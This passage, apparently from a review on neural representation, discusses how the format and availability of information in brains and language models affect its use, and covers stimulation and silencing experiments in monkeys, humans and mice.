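Some useful properties may also become less prominent. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports brain scans of people looking at objects whose shape and category varied independently. The researchers measured how well the similarities between activity patterns matched the objects' similarities in shape and in category. The match for category rose from −6% in the primary visual cortex to 40% in the front part of the ventral temporal cortex, while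 the match for shape fell from 18% to 10%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from monkeys, because a property can account for less of the overall similarity between patterns and still be easy to decode. A linear reader needs only one direction in which the activity varies with the property.

The format of information in a brain area can also improve over time. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, studied images that are hard for artificial networks without feedback loops. For many of these images, a linear decoder could not identify the object from the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex until 150 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. The top layers of such networks predicted about half of the variance in the first part of the neural response, but less than 20% in this later period. Kar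 and colleagues conclude that the brain uses loops between neurons to finish identifying the object. An area may therefore hold information "in a usable format" at 200 milliseconds but not at 100.

### Linear decoding as a standard

Most of these experiments use a linear decoder to test whether a format is usable. The main justification is that a neuron can compute something close to a weighted sum of its inputs. *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) defines an explicit representation as one that biological neurons can decode in a single step, and treats linear decoding as a test for it.

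Limiting the decoder is also practical because, as Baker and colleagues note, a complex one can need a prohibitive amount of data. A complex decoder can also hide a difference in format between two areas, since one that is powerful enough could succeed with both.

Recent work offers some support for the assumption. *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* starts from the idea that people's visual judgements resemble linear decoding. If they do, changes in an irrelevant feature should disrupt a judgement unless the neurons encode the two features along separate directions. In monkeys' V4, the researchers found that the direction for an object's position was at right angles to those for several other features, so a weighted sum of the neurons' activity could track position and ignore the other features. A linear reader would need this arrangement,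 but a nonlinear reader could also use it.

The linear standard can be too strict for real neurons. Baker and colleagues point out that single neurons can perform nonlinear operations. Suppose a neuron adds r1 and r2, but one of its branches also produces a strong inhibitory signal when both inputs arrive together. This neuron could compute the exclusive-or in one step, even though a logistic reader extracts 0 bits about it from the same state.

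The standard can also be too lax, because a decoder usually has access to every neuron in the recording, while a later neuron in the brain receives input from only some of those neurons. Having fewer inputs can make decoding much less accurate. In Hung and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy for individual objects was 72% with 256 sites but about 49% with 100.

The way information is spread across neurons also matters when later neurons connect to only a few of them. Suppose that one neuron out of a hundred fires when food is on the left and the others have nothing to do with food. We could recombine the hundred activities, using a mathematical rotation, so that each neuron carries a small part of the signal about food. A linear decoder with access to all hundred would do just as well as before, because it could adjust its weights to undo the rotation. But a later neuron connected to only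 ten of them could lose most of the signal. Before the rotation, that later neuron would get the whole signal if the food neuron was among its ten, and none of it otherwise. The two arrangements have the same format as measured by linear decodability, but they may not be equally usable in a sparsely connected brain.

A better test would match the decoder to what we know about the reader. An experimenter could limit the decoder to as many inputs as a typical neuron receives, or allow two stages of processing if two stages separate the state from the behaviour. The definition of usable information permits any of these families of decoders, but we often can't tell from anatomy which one is right.

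According to Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, a decoding model should in principle use neural activity to predict what happens next in the brain or in behaviour. But most decoders work backwards from the activity to the picture that the animal saw. They can therefore show what information is present and in what format, but finding out whether later neurons read that information requires other kinds of experiment.

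### Readers with a key

Encryption shows that usable information depends on the reader. Xu and colleagues consider a message encrypted with RSA, a common method in which the encryption key is public but only the recipient has the decryption key. Someone with unlimited computing time could recover the message without the decryption key, so the encrypted text carries as much information about any topic as the original. But for a reader that can only process ordinary language, the usable information is close to zero until someone decrypts the message.

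Some ciphers are stronger than this. If the sender combines each bit of the message with a fresh random bit by exclusive-or, the encrypted text alone carries no information about the message, so no amount of computation can recover it. The earlier two-unit example has the same structure, with r1 as the encrypted bit, r2 as the key and s as the message. The full state contains the message because it contains both the encrypted bit and the key, but a logistic reader can't compute their exclusive-or.

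Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key and the means to use it. Similarly, we could say that the retina represents objects for its owner, because the rest of the owner's visual system can decode the retinal signals, but not for an eavesdropper with limited computing power.

The comparison with a cipher is helpful but imperfect. Cryptographers design ciphers so that outsiders can't read them even with a great deal of data and effort. The retina's signals are difficult to interpret because objects look different from different positions and in different light. An outsider with enough recordings can learn to deal with this, much as artificial networks have learned to recognise objects in photographs. Training is most of what the outsider lacks, and a linear decoder needs it too. Hung and colleagues'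 classifiers could read the inferotemporal cortex only after the researchers had supplied the correct label for many examples.

If we count the whole visual system as a permitted reader, the retina's format becomes usable, because almost anything an animal can ever work out from a state would be usable by definition. The distinction between format and information is more informative when we specify which stage reads the state. A neuron that takes a weighted sum of the retina's output can't use object identity, but one that takes a weighted sum of activity in the inferotemporal cortex can. Under Kirsh's measure, the same difference would be in how much computation remains to identify the object.

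### Availability

A process can't use a signal that never reaches it, whatever the signal's format. Baker and colleagues call this aspect of usability "availability". Information in one brain area is usable in another only if activity in the first can influence the second quickly enough and without losing the information. A linear decoder can completely miss a lack of availability, because the experimenter's electrodes provide a connection that the brain may not have.

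The example with two units shows how availability differs from format. If a later area receives input from r1 but not from r2, it can't determine whether exactly one unit is active, however powerful its neurons are, because r1 alone carries 0 bits about that. If the area receives both signals but can only take weighted sums, extra processing would let it determine this. When one signal is missing, the area needs a new connection or another source of the missing information.

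Timing can have the same effect as a missing connection. In experiments by Kar and colleagues, object identity in many hard images became linearly readable only after 150 milliseconds. A process that has to decide before then can't use the readable form, even if it is connected to all the right neurons.

Availability also depends on the user. A skill may be available for movement but not for speech. For example, a cook who can flip an egg without breaking it may respond to the feel of the spatula in ways they can't describe. Availability can also depend on circumstances. Some people can recall a telephone number only with the phone in their hand.

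It can be hard to tell whether information is missing or just badly formatted. After damage to the visual cortex, some people say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess whether something is there, a condition known as blindsight. Some visual information evidently affects the guess. It may not reach the areas that produce conscious reports, or it may reach them in a form they can't use, and the patient would say the same thing in both cases. Recordings from those areas could help distinguish these possibilities. If a flexible decoder could recover the stimulus there but a linear one couldn't, the problem would more likely be the format. If even the flexible decoder found nothing in a large amount of data, the information probably never arrived.

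## Format as structure: maps, sentences and separated factors

We can also describe a format by its structure, meaning how the parts of a state relate to each other and whether those relations match relations in the world. A street map and a set of written directions can contain the same information about a town, but only the map's parts are arranged like the streets.

The philosopher Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, defines a format by the operations a system can perform on it and by what those operations leave unchanged. In programming, a list has an order and a set does not, so sorting or finding the third item makes sense only for a list. Adding "apple" to a list always makes it longer, but adding it to a set that already contains "apple" changes nothing. These rules hold regardless of what, if anything, the items stand for.

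### The same information with different amounts of work

In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in either one from the other. The two are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other.

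One of their examples is a physics problem about weights hanging from ropes and pulleys. The solver can work from a list of sentences or from a diagram, using the same laws of physics in both cases. With the list, the solver has to keep searching for other sentences that mention the same rope. The diagram helps mainly by reducing this search, because the rope leads to the next pulley and the facts needed for each step are close together.

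Suppose a maze has 40 junctions with three corridors meeting at each, which makes 60 corridors, and a list describes each corridor in one sentence, in random order. To find every corridor that leaves a junction, a reader has to check all 60 sentences. Exploring ten junctions this way takes 600 checks, while a reader with a map looks at only 30 lines.

As with any format, the advantage depends on the reader. A computer could sort the sentences by junction and find the right ones almost immediately.

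### Maps and mental images

Map-like formats, which philosophers also call iconic, preserve relations such as distance and direction. Adding an eleventh landmark to a map takes one mark, which fixes its distance from the other ten. Recording those distances in sentences about pairs of landmarks would take ten new sentences. Maps are worse at representing alternatives. A sentence can say that the food is in the north corner or the south corner, but a mark on a map has to go in one corner unless the map-maker adds a symbol for "or", which works more like a word.

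The best-known evidence that people think in a map-like format comes from *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971). Eight adults looked at pairs of drawings of objects made from cubes and decided whether both showed the same object. When the objects were the same, the time to answer rose linearly with the angle between them, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to 4 to 6 seconds at 180 degrees. It rose just as steeply for rotations in depth as for rotations of the flat picture. People seemed to turn an image of one object at about 60 degrees a second until it matched the other.

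The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images have a spatial format. Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978) had people memorise a map of an imaginary island, focus on one place in their mental image, and scan to another. Scanning took longer when the places were further apart on the map.

Zenon Pylyshyn thought that the format could be quite different, perhaps closer to a description. People know that longer journeys take longer, so they may reproduce that timing when asked to imagine a journey. If distance were built into the format, its effect on timing should be hard to avoid, but Pylyshyn (1981) reported that the effect disappeared when people used the same kind of image to judge the compass direction from one place to another.

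This explanation is less convincing for Shepard and Metzler's result because participants only had to compare the objects. But Pylyshyn (1979) also found that the apparent speed of rotation depended on how hard the comparison was, which is surprising if people turn a whole image and then inspect it.

Anderson (1978) argued that reaction times alone can't settle the dispute, because they depend on both the format and the process. A description could produce Shepard and Metzler's steady rise in reaction time with angle if the process updated its angles a few degrees at a time, and a picture could produce the same reaction time at every angle if the process could turn it by any amount in one step. Kosslyn and colleagues later found in brain scans that the size of an imagined object affected which part of the primary visual cortex was active. Neighbouring neurons in this area respond to neighbouring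 parts of the visual field, so the finding favours a spatial layout. It doesn't show that later processes use distances across the cortex to answer questions about the image.

### Sentences

In a sentence-like format, parts combine by rules, and their order or role affects the meaning of the whole. "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" use the same words but mean different things. According to the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor developed in 1975, much of thinking works this way. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025) explain in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* that this language is formal, unlike English or Spanish, and that most thinking would consist of inferences over its sentences.

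A system that stores information as sentences can apply rules to their form, whatever they are about. From "if A then B" and "A", it can infer "B", whether A is about food or the weather. Sentences also make negation and generalisation easy, as in "no corridor on the left contains food". Spatial questions take more computation because the system has to calculate relations that a map would show directly.

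Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that thought must have such a format. People can think indefinitely many new thoughts, and anyone who can think that the dog chases the cat can also think that the cat chases the dog. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this required language-like parts, which most neural networks lacked. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* repeats David Chalmers's reply that other formats may be enough and cites later evidence that networks can approximate this ability without explicit symbols and rules.

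The hypothesis had a revival in 2022 with *The Best Game in Town*, by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum. They list six features of a language of thought:

- separate constituents
- roles that stay the same when different things fill them
- a structure of predicates and arguments, as in "chases(dog, cat)"
- logical operators such as "not" and "or"
- availability for many kinds of inference
- abstract content

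They claim that these features tend to occur together, and look for them in perception, infants and animals, and adult reasoning. For example, people can forget the colour of an object they have just seen but remember its orientation, which suggests that memory stores the two as separate constituents.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a brain with one map for colour and another for orientation could also lose one and keep the other. Logical operators would be stronger evidence, since maps represent them poorly. The title of a later article by the same three researchers, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023), gives the idea the modest status of a working hypothesis.

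A list of numbers can also have sentence-like structure. One method, the tensor product, gives each role and each filler its own vector. To store a yellow triangle, we multiply each filler f by its role r and add the results:

M = f_yellow r_colourᵀ + f_triangle r_shapeᵀ

If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, multiplying M by r_shape gives back f_triangle, because the colour term becomes zero. The same operation finds the shape of any object, but the format takes up space. If each filler has 100 numbers and each role has 10, M has 1,000 numbers. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) uses this kind of binding to keep features separate from their contents.

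### Equivariance

In machine learning, a state is equivariant if a change in the input produces a matching change in the state. If g is a change to the input x, such as a rotation, and F is the function that produces the state, then

F(g·x) = ρ(g)·F(x)

where ρ(g) is the matching change. Complete invariance to g is the special case in which ρ(g) does nothing.

Suppose a state encodes an object's angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ). When the object turns by 30 degrees, the pair moves 30 degrees around a circle. A system with this format can predict the result of a turn by applying the rotation to its own state, without observing the object again. A convolutional network, a common design for processing images, is equivariant to shifts. Moving a picture a few pixels to the right moves the activity in the first layers to the right as well, except near the picture's borders, so what the network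 learns about an edge in one place applies elsewhere.

Predicting or undoing a change takes little computation when a representation is equivariant. But a later process that needs only the object's identity still has to remove the effect of position. Equivariance also doesn't explain by itself why reaction times in mental rotation rise linearly with angle, because a single multiplication can turn the pair (cos θ, sin θ) by 180 degrees as easily as by 10. The linear rise requires a process that moves in small steps.

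### Disentanglement

A state is disentangled if it holds separate factors, such as an object's shape, size and position, in separate components. A process that uses only the size can then read just that component. Combinations of factors, such as the exclusive-or of two separate units, can still be hard to read.

Many researchers hoped that disentanglement would help networks handle new combinations of familiar features. A person who has seen only blue squares and red circles can still recognise a red square, presumably because they represent colour and shape separately.

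Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then try to redraw it. One set of images showed simple shapes that varied in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The researchers trained six versions of the network, which differed in how strongly the training encouraged disentanglement, and left out some combinations:

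- **A small gap.** They divided each factor into three ranges, which gave 243 combinations, and removed one, such as small ellipses at certain angles in the bottom right corner.
- **A large gap.** They removed every square on the right side of the image. The networks still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

All the networks could fill the small gap and none could fill the large one, however disentangled they were. When they failed, the less disentangled networks tended to draw a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones drew a similar shape that had appeared there in training. Results were similar on a second set of images, which showed coloured three-dimensional scenes. Montero and colleagues also gave the correct factors directly to a network that only had to draw the image. Its error was lower, but it still failed to draw the missing combination. Filling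 the small gap is therefore weak evidence of recombination, because a network can do it by copying very similar images.

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, looked for the cause in a simpler task. A network received separate codes for a horizontal position x and a vertical position y, and had to draw one bright spot at that position. The training positions formed a square ring that left out the middle, although every value of x and of y occurred somewhere in the ring. When asked for a spot in the middle, the network drew several spots, roughly a sum of training images that shared the right x or the right y. Its later layers had mixed the two factors back together. The network succeeded when changes to its design or training data made it keep the factors separate all the way through to the image.

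These results suggest that separating factors in one state is not enough if later stages don't preserve the separation, though some form of separation may still be necessary. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that under standard training, a network can generalise to new combinations, in the sense they define, only if its state is a sum of parts, one for each concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. They found this structure to some degree in three families of vision models, and models with more of it generalised better. The parts can be directions across many units, so a state can have this structure without a separate unit for each factor.

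*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) says the relationship is still debated and notes that Montero and colleagues' studies covered only networks trained without labels and networks with a separate slot for each object. The type of combination also matters. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, a 2024 study by Montero and colleagues found that highly disentangled models still failed when the factors interacted. Rotation and shape interact, for example, because a 90-degree turn changes how an ellipse looks but not how a square looks.

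### Analogue representation

Maps, images and equivariant states all preserve some structure of the thing they represent. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that they work in the same way as an ordinary thermometer. In an analogue representation, some physical magnitude P, such as the height of the liquid, follows the magnitude Q that it represents:

if q1 ≤ q2, then P(q1) ≤ P(q2)

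The representation can be discrete. If the liquid in a thermometer moves in steps of 1 centimetre from 0 to 100, it has only 101 heights for indefinitely many temperatures. Several temperatures therefore share a height, but a higher temperature never has a lower height. A digital display is different, because the pattern "15" is not a larger amount of anything than the pattern "14".

Maley extends the definition by adding dimensions. A simple floor plan preserves only positions. A greyscale photograph preserves the positions of points in a scene, and the shade at each point also varies with the amount of light there.

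Maley also treats place cells as an example, claiming that nearby cells represent nearby locations. But neighbouring cells in the hippocampus often fire for unrelated locations. If place cells preserve the layout of a maze, they must do so through some other relation, such as how often two cells fire together.

Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, objects that an analogue format becomes a structural representation only when some operation uses the relations between the states. Adding dimensions makes no difference if nothing compares the states along them. Maley treats such operations as part of the computation and holds that the format is the same with or without them. Their disagreement is partly about where to draw the line between usable format and actual use.

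### Whether resemblance gives a state its content

Structural resemblance, which some philosophers think explains why a state is about one thing and not another, can't explain this alone because it is too easy to find. In Maley's example, a thermometer shows 0, 1 and 2 degrees with heights of 12, 44 and 5 centimetres. If we invent an ordering in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5, the heights preserve the order of the temperatures. If we can invent relations freely enough, we can match a rat's cognitive map to countless things besides the maze. Maley rules out the invented ordering by requiring real magnitudes, but a real magnitude can still vary with many things at once.

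Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend a more demanding account. The state must resemble something relevant to the task, and this resemblance must guide the system's actions. The system must also be able to use the state when the thing is absent, as in planning a route, and to detect when the state doesn't match it. They sort the objections into five types.

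Some critics hold that only whole people and animals represent anything, so it is nonsense to say that a part of the brain does. Lee and Calder reply that a whole and its parts can share a property. For example, planets and atoms both rotate in the same sense of the word.

Marco Facchin argues that even the structure of a thermostat's metal strip corresponds to changes in temperature, and that some detectors can meet the other conditions too. Lee and Calder reply that a map used to plan routes has a much richer correspondence, or that we could simply accept the more elaborate detectors as representations. On either reply, maps and detectors differ in degree.

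Resemblance isn't enough for content, since two houses built to the same plan resemble each other but neither is about the other. Lee and Calder reply that a rat's success depends on how closely its map matches the maze, and that calling the map accurate or inaccurate describes this dependence. To settle which maze the map is about, they would look at the task or add another theory of content, such as one based on biological function. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that resemblance itself supplies the content, because the content now depends largely on how the map is used.

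**Better theories do without representations.** A Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with two weighted arms that rise and gradually close a valve as the engine speeds up. We can describe the whole process with equations, without saying that the arms represent the speed. Some researchers hope to explain thinking in the same way, and have predicted when people solving puzzles about gears will switch to a better strategy. Lee and Calder regard such equations as useful tools compatible with structural representations.

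Critics can also accept the best theory, even if it seems to involve structural representations, but argue that it has been misread and that the states it describes are not representations.

Artiga (2026) examines the stronger claim that using a structural correspondence makes a state part of a distinctive kind of representation. Maley repeats Artiga's earlier warning that the map in the primary visual cortex might be a by-product of saving energy during development. If so, later processes could use the neurons' activity without using their arrangement.

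### Simple formats in language models

Klein uses the definition of format by operations to argue that large language models process language differently from people. Most of these models are transformers, which hold a vector for each word or part of a word and update the vectors layer by layer. Klein divides formats into three families: those with no order, such as sets; linear ones, such as lists; and those with more structure than a list, such as the trees linguists use to show how words group into phrases. Klein assumes that people need the third kind for language.

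In a transformer without masking, every position can affect every other. If X is the input and P shuffles its rows, then

T(PX) = P·T(X)

The basic operations are equivariant to shuffling, a property Klein calls permutation invariance. They treat the words as an unordered collection, so "cats eat fish" and "fish eat cats" would be the same. Engineers solve this by adding a code for each word's position to its vector.

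Most models that generate text also use masking, which stops later words from affecting earlier ones. The vectors for "when lions eat humans" are virtually the same whether or not more words follow. Klein takes this to mean that the format is at most linear, because building a tree often requires a later word to change the role of an earlier one. In a sentence that begins "To fish, you", whether "fish" is a verb depends on the words that follow, but the model can't use them to revise its vector for "fish".

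Klein admits that the argument isn't conclusive, since the vector for a later word could contain the whole tree up to that point, but sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this. The tensor product is one possible format, because it lets a single vector hold many fillers bound to their roles. The shuffling and masking results don't show whether trained models use anything like it.

The models' behaviour suggests that they do represent phrases. Wei Liu and colleagues (2025), whose abstract appears in *LLMs and tree-structuring*, asked 372 people and models including ChatGPT to infer which words to delete from a sentence. Both tended to delete whole phrases. Klein can accept this, because a format without tree structure, such as a list, can still describe a tree. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise Klein's position, the models can represent complex structures, including those of language,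 in formats much simpler than ours.

The assumption about people is also open to question, because *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026) suggests that the human language system may use a distributed code similar to that of language models. Mallory doubts that a model has only one format. Attention, the operation that lets one position draw on others, compares vectors, so it can use relations between them that no single vector contains. Some codes for words may be arbitrary labels, while other parts of the same model have analogue or structural formats.

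## Testing whether a brain uses the information it carries

A brain state can carry useful information in a usable format even if no later process uses it. To show that the brain uses the information, a researcher has to show that changing the state changes later processing or the animal's behavior, and that the change is the kind we would expect from what the state is supposed to represent. For example, if some neurons represent upward motion, making them fire should make the animal act as if something were moving upward, not just make it slow or clumsy.

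In the frog example from Baker and colleagues, stimulating the prey-detecting neurons passes this test and a stroke does not, because only the stimulation makes the frog act as if there were prey.

Pohl and colleagues also define functionality in causal terms. An experimenter can show that a neural response is functional by intervening on it and checking whether this changes the information that later processes have about the feature. In their apple example, activity from the response that guides the decision to eat might spill over into an area with no role in the decision. Another area might only monitor what the person does. Activity in both areas could vary with ripeness and predict whether the person eats the apple, yet have no effect on the choice.

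Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* lists two kinds of intervention among the usual criteria in memory research. In negative alteration, the experimenter blocks or impairs a pattern of activity, which should reduce the behaviour. In positive alteration, the experimenter recreates the pattern, which should produce the behaviour even if nobody has trained the animal to respond to the stimulation.

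### Motion

In the middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's visual cortex, each neuron fires most for motion in one direction, its preferred direction. Neighbouring neurons tend to prefer the same direction, so a weak electric current can excite many neurons that all prefer, say, upward motion. Salzman, Britten and Newsome used this arrangement in an experiment described by Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990).

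A monkey watched a patch of dots. Some of the dots moved together, either in the preferred direction of the neurons at the electrode or in the opposite direction, and the rest flickered at random. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. On a random half of the trials, a 10-microamp current ran through the electrode while the dots were visible.

The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it pushed them towards the preferred direction. If the current had been equally likely to push choices either way at each site, at least 29 of the 30 would have shifted towards the preferred direction in only about one in 35 million experiments. The current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction at one site, and another 20.1% at a second site.

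Newsome and colleagues think it highly probable that the current altered the sensory signal rather than triggering a particular eye movement, because the positions of the lights varied widely between sites and had no systematic relation to the direction of motion. They are less certain which neurons the current excited. Current of this strength directly activates cells within about 85 micrometres, but some of it probably reached neighbouring columns.

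They also damaged MT by injecting a neurotoxin. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction on the affected side of its visual field. It could still judge direction normally on the other side, and could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes normally on the affected side. Even a loss this specific does not show what MT contributes. Newsome and colleagues point out that MT might only supply a steady drive that another area needs in order to work. The stimulation results count against this, because a nonspecific drive should not favour the preferred direction.

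Most MT neurons also respond to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that is a cue to depth. In *Cortical area MT and the perception of stereoscopic depth*, DeAngelis, Cumming and Newsome (1998) note that such neurons may exist without contributing to depth perception. When the researchers stimulated clusters of MT neurons that preferred similar depths, the monkeys' judgements shifted towards those depths.

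Stimulation can also help show how later processes use a signal. In *Linking neural population formatting to function*, monkeys reported the direction of moving dots while an electric current stimulated neurons that preferred a different direction. When the current was applied to MT, the monkeys tended to choose a direction midway between the two. When it was applied to part of the prefrontal cortex, they sometimes chose one direction and sometimes the other. Later processes seem to average the signals in MT, whereas signals in the prefrontal cortex seem to compete until one determines the choice.

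### Faces

The fusiform face area, on the underside of the human brain, responds more to faces than to other objects. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes there in people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures, which gives researchers a rare chance to stimulate it. In *Electrical stimulation of human fusiform face-selective regions distorts face perception*, Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012) stimulated the area in one patient, Ron Blackwell, after locating two face-selective patches with brain scans and recordings.

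Blackwell was looking at Parvizi when the current came on. He said that Parvizi's features seemed to droop and told him, "You were someone else" (Medical Xpress, 2012). Parvizi's face looked normal again as soon as the current stopped. Other objects in the room looked the same throughout. Faces did not change when the experimenters only pretended to stimulate, or when they used nearby electrodes that were not face-selective.

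The experiment links the region to faces in particular, but its result is less specific than the one in MT. Nobody predicted how Parvizi's face would change. The current also did not significantly impair Blackwell's ability to name famous people from pictures. The stimulated patches may matter more for how a face looks than for recognising whose it is, or famous faces may be easy to name even when they look distorted.

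Later cases come closer to showing that activity in the region can make someone see a face. One patient in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reported seeing a face during stimulation while his eyes were closed. Only one of the three stimulated sites had any effect. The other two were also face-selective and only a centimetre away, so a strong response to faces did not guarantee that stimulating a site would change what he saw.

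Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014), in *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, found a similar mismatch between the two halves of the brain. In ten patients, five with electrodes on the left and five with electrodes on the right, both sides showed face-selective responses. Stimulation on the right changed how faces looked, but stimulation on the left mostly produced effects unrelated to faces, such as flashes of light.

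Damage to the fusiform gyrus can cause prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise faces, but Rangarajan and colleagues caution that such damage often extends into the fibres that connect other areas. Electrical stimulation can also affect areas beyond its target. In *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, stimulating any one of four face-selective regions in a patient made distant regions less face-selective, including some in the other half of the brain. So if a patient sees a face distort during stimulation, we can't be confident that the patch under the electrode is responsible.

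### Place cells

Robinson and colleagues carried out a positive alteration when they made mice lick early by activating place cells for the reward zone. Their experiment also meets the stricter requirement about content, because activating place cells for a different location did not have the same effect. Barnstedt and colleagues carried out a negative alteration when they reduced licking by silencing hippocampal neurons. The two teams manipulated different cells in different tasks, so their results together support a general claim about the hippocampus better than a claim about any particular group of neurons.

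Mace raises a further problem for experiments on memory. Reactivating a group of neurons also affects their synapses and the molecules inside them, and any of these could store the memory. Researchers usually choose the boundaries of the group to suit their equipment, so an experiment can show that something in the group matters without showing which part carries the content. This is more of a problem for the claim that place cells store the mouse's memory of where the reward is than for the claim that their firing affects licking.

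### Readable information that seems unused

In *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance* (2007), Williams, Dang and Kanwisher scanned people while they categorised objects in a task hard enough to produce errors. The researchers could decode an object's category from two parts of the visual cortex: the early areas, which are laid out like a map of the visual field, and the lateral occipital complex, a later region that responds to shape. Patterns in the later region carried more information about the category when people answered correctly than when they made a mistake, but patterns in the early areas showed no such difference.

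This suggests that people don't answer using the category information that a scanner picks up in the early areas. The early areas may still contribute, since the later region gets most of its visual input through them. The experiment is also correlational, so a lapse of attention could have weakened the patterns in the later region and separately caused the mistake.

Face-selective regions also contain readable information about things other than faces. To test whether this information plays any causal role, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) stimulated face-selective sites in a patient while he looked at objects such as a ball and a box. He saw parts of faces on them. Stimulating colour-selective sites made him see rainbows. The information about other objects therefore seems to have contributed little to what he saw. But electrical current excites a whole patch of cortex at once, which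 probably favours its dominant signal. To test the weaker information fairly, an experimenter would have to recreate the fine pattern that carries it.

Even within MT, animals use information from some neurons and neglect information from others. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* describes stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys judging direction. In two of them, stimulating sites that were not selective for depth strongly biased the judgements, but stimulating depth-selective sites had little or no effect. Neurons at both kinds of site carried information about direction. These two monkeys had apparently come to rely on neurons selective for direction alone.

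The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is a more surprising case. As a monkey watches moving dots, the firing of many LIP neurons rises steadily to a level at which the monkey commits to an answer. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from LIP and MT during such a task, then silenced each area with a drug. Activity in LIP predicted the monkeys' choices much better than activity in MT. But silencing MT severely impaired their judgements, while silencing LIP had no measurable effect on them. We know the drug affected LIP because it altered the monkeys' choices in a control task where they could look at either of two targets.

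Other researchers have changed monkeys' decisions by stimulating LIP. Pohl and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which stimulation altered how quickly monkeys reported a direction, as evidence that LIP is functional as a representation of the strength of the evidence. The two results are compatible because a signal can influence a decision when an experimenter strengthens it, even if the brain can make the decision without it.

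Sometimes a brain uses only a small part of the information an area carries. Newsome and colleagues had already found a hint of this in MT, where most single neurons distinguished directions about as well as the whole monkey. The thresholds of 76% of 60 neurons were within a factor of two of the monkey's own. An animal that could combine thousands of such neurons should do much better than any one of them, unless the neurons make the same errors at the same time.

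Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) tested that possibility in *High-precision coding in visual cortex* by recording up to 50,000 neurons at once in mice. A decoder using activity from the primary visual cortex could distinguish stripes whose orientations differed by only 0.35 degrees, almost 100 times less than the differences mice can detect in behavioural experiments. Shared errors were evidently not severe enough to remove the information. Variation in these neurons also did not explain the variation in the mice's choices on a similar task. Stringer and colleagues conclude that later stages of processing limit the mice's performance. The decoder had advantages that those stages may lack, such as access to every recorded neuron. The finding concerns the finest detail in the signal and does not establish how much of the coarser information about orientation the mice use.

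Information about a task can also be spread over most of the brain. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), the International Brain Laboratory recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas from 139 mice. Each mouse saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Signals about the patch appeared first in the visual areas, then in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, as did responses to the reward.

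The patch also appeared more often on one side for long stretches, so mice could improve their guesses by remembering which side was more likely. A companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), found that the mice's expectation about the side could be decoded in 20–30% of brain regions, including early visual areas and areas that control movement.

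These recordings make decodability much weaker evidence of use. If almost every area carries information about the coming movement, finding it in one more area gives little reason to think that area helps choose the movement. Many areas probably receive a copy of the command, perhaps so that they can allow for the movement's effects on what the mouse sees and feels. But decisions might instead be distributed across many areas, and the recordings can't distinguish these possibilities because the experimenters did not intervene.

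### Compensation and side effects

The brain may normally use an area even if silencing it has no effect. Suppose two areas hold the same signal and a later process follows whichever is stronger. Silencing either area alone will make no difference, but silencing both will ruin performance. Erlich and colleagues found something similar in rats doing the click task. The parietal cortex's influence became obvious only when they also silenced the frontal area.

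The brain can also reorganise after an area stops working. With daily practice, a monkey with a small lesion in MT performed as well as before within a week. Another monkey lost all of MT on one side. Its judgements of motion improved after the first week but never fully recovered, so other pathways must have taken over part of MT's role. Someone who tested only the first monkey after a week might have concluded that MT has nothing to do with judging motion.

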